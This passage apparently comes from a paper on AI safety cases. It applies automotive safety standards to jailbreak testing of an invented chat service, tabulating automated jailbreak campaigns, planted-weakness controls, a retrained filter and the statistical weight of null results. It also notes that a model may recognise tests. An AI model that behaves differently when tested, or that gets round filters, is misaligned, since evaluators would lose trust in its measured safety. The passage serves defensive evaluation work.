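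Some fields will be hard to fill in. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare test prompts with, and considers building one more urgent than enlarging benchmarks. The template also has no fields for repairs, defeaters or monitoring, which driving practice can add.

The entry below combines the two for an invented chat service. "None" in the last column means that no current guidance in either field requires the information. Any driving standard listed there requires something similar for cars.

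| Field | Entry | Required by |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Ransomware code from the service adds less than $5 million of damage a year | UL 4600 |
| Space | English text conversations on the hosted service, with filters on; no images, files or other languages | ISO 21448 and UL 4600, as an ODD |
| Definition of success | A jailbreak that gets useful answers to at least eight of ten requests | None |
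| Trial unit | One automated campaign of 40 hours, 20,000 prompts and $1,000, with a new random seed and nothing carried over | None |
| Positive control | 20 versions with risk above the limit; the campaign succeeds against 16, so q₁ is 80% | None |
| Acceptable versions | 20 versions with risk below the limit; the campaign succeeds against one, so q₀ is 5% | None |
| Weight needed | The odds that the risk exceeds the limit must fall from even to 1 in 20 against | None |
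| Result before repair | One campaign, one jailbreak, after 31 hours | ISO 21448, as a known hazardous scenario |
| Repair | A retrained filter; refusals of 500 harmless programming questions rise from five to 15 | ISO 21448 |
| Result after repair | Three campaigns with requests the repair team has not seen; no jailbreak | None for the number of campaigns |
| Weight of the null result | See below | None |
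| Defeaters | The campaigns share an attacking model and a judge; the planted weaknesses may be too easy; the model may recognise tests | UL 4600 in part, through its pitfalls |
| Monitoring | The claim is false if more than ten accounts a month get working ransomware code | UL 4600, as an SPI |

The monitoring threshold follows from the claim. If each account that gets the code causes $40,000 of damage on average, 10 accounts a month cause $4.8 million a year, and 11 would exceed the limit. The developer would also have to check the $40,000 average, because a single attack on a hospital could cost far more.

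The upper limit on the success rate after the repair depends heavily on what counts as a trial. If the developer treated the 60,000 prompts as independent trials, the 95% upper limit on the success rate per prompt would be 0.005%. But the campaigns are the real trials, and with three of them the 95% upper limit on a campaign's chance of success is 63%.

Each campaign that finds no jailbreak divides the odds by 0.95/0.20, or 4.75. Three independent campaigns would divide them by 107, well above the required factor of 20. But all three use the same attacking model and judge, so they could all miss the same jailbreak. If the developer cautiously counts them as one trial, the factor is only 4.75. It drops to 1.7 if the developer also uses the less favourable ends of the 95% intervals for q₁ and q₀.

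The developer can therefore cite the campaigns in the safety case as evidence that the repair helped, but the campaigns are not enough to support the claim about damage. A fourth campaign of the same kind would add little evidence. A search with a different attacking model and judge would add more. If that search had the same detection rates as the earlier campaigns and independent blind spots, another null result would bring the factor to about 23.

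That would meet the requirement on the best estimates but not on the cautious ones. To meet it on both, the developer could run three different searches and measure each on 100 unsafe and 100 acceptable versions. If the detection rates stayed at 80% and 5%, three independent null results would divide the odds by about 28, even at the less favourable ends of the intervals. The 600 control campaigns would cost $600,000 at $1,000 each. A large developer would probably have less trouble paying for them than building 100 unsafe versions with realistic weaknesses and finding 100 others that everyone accepts as safe enough.
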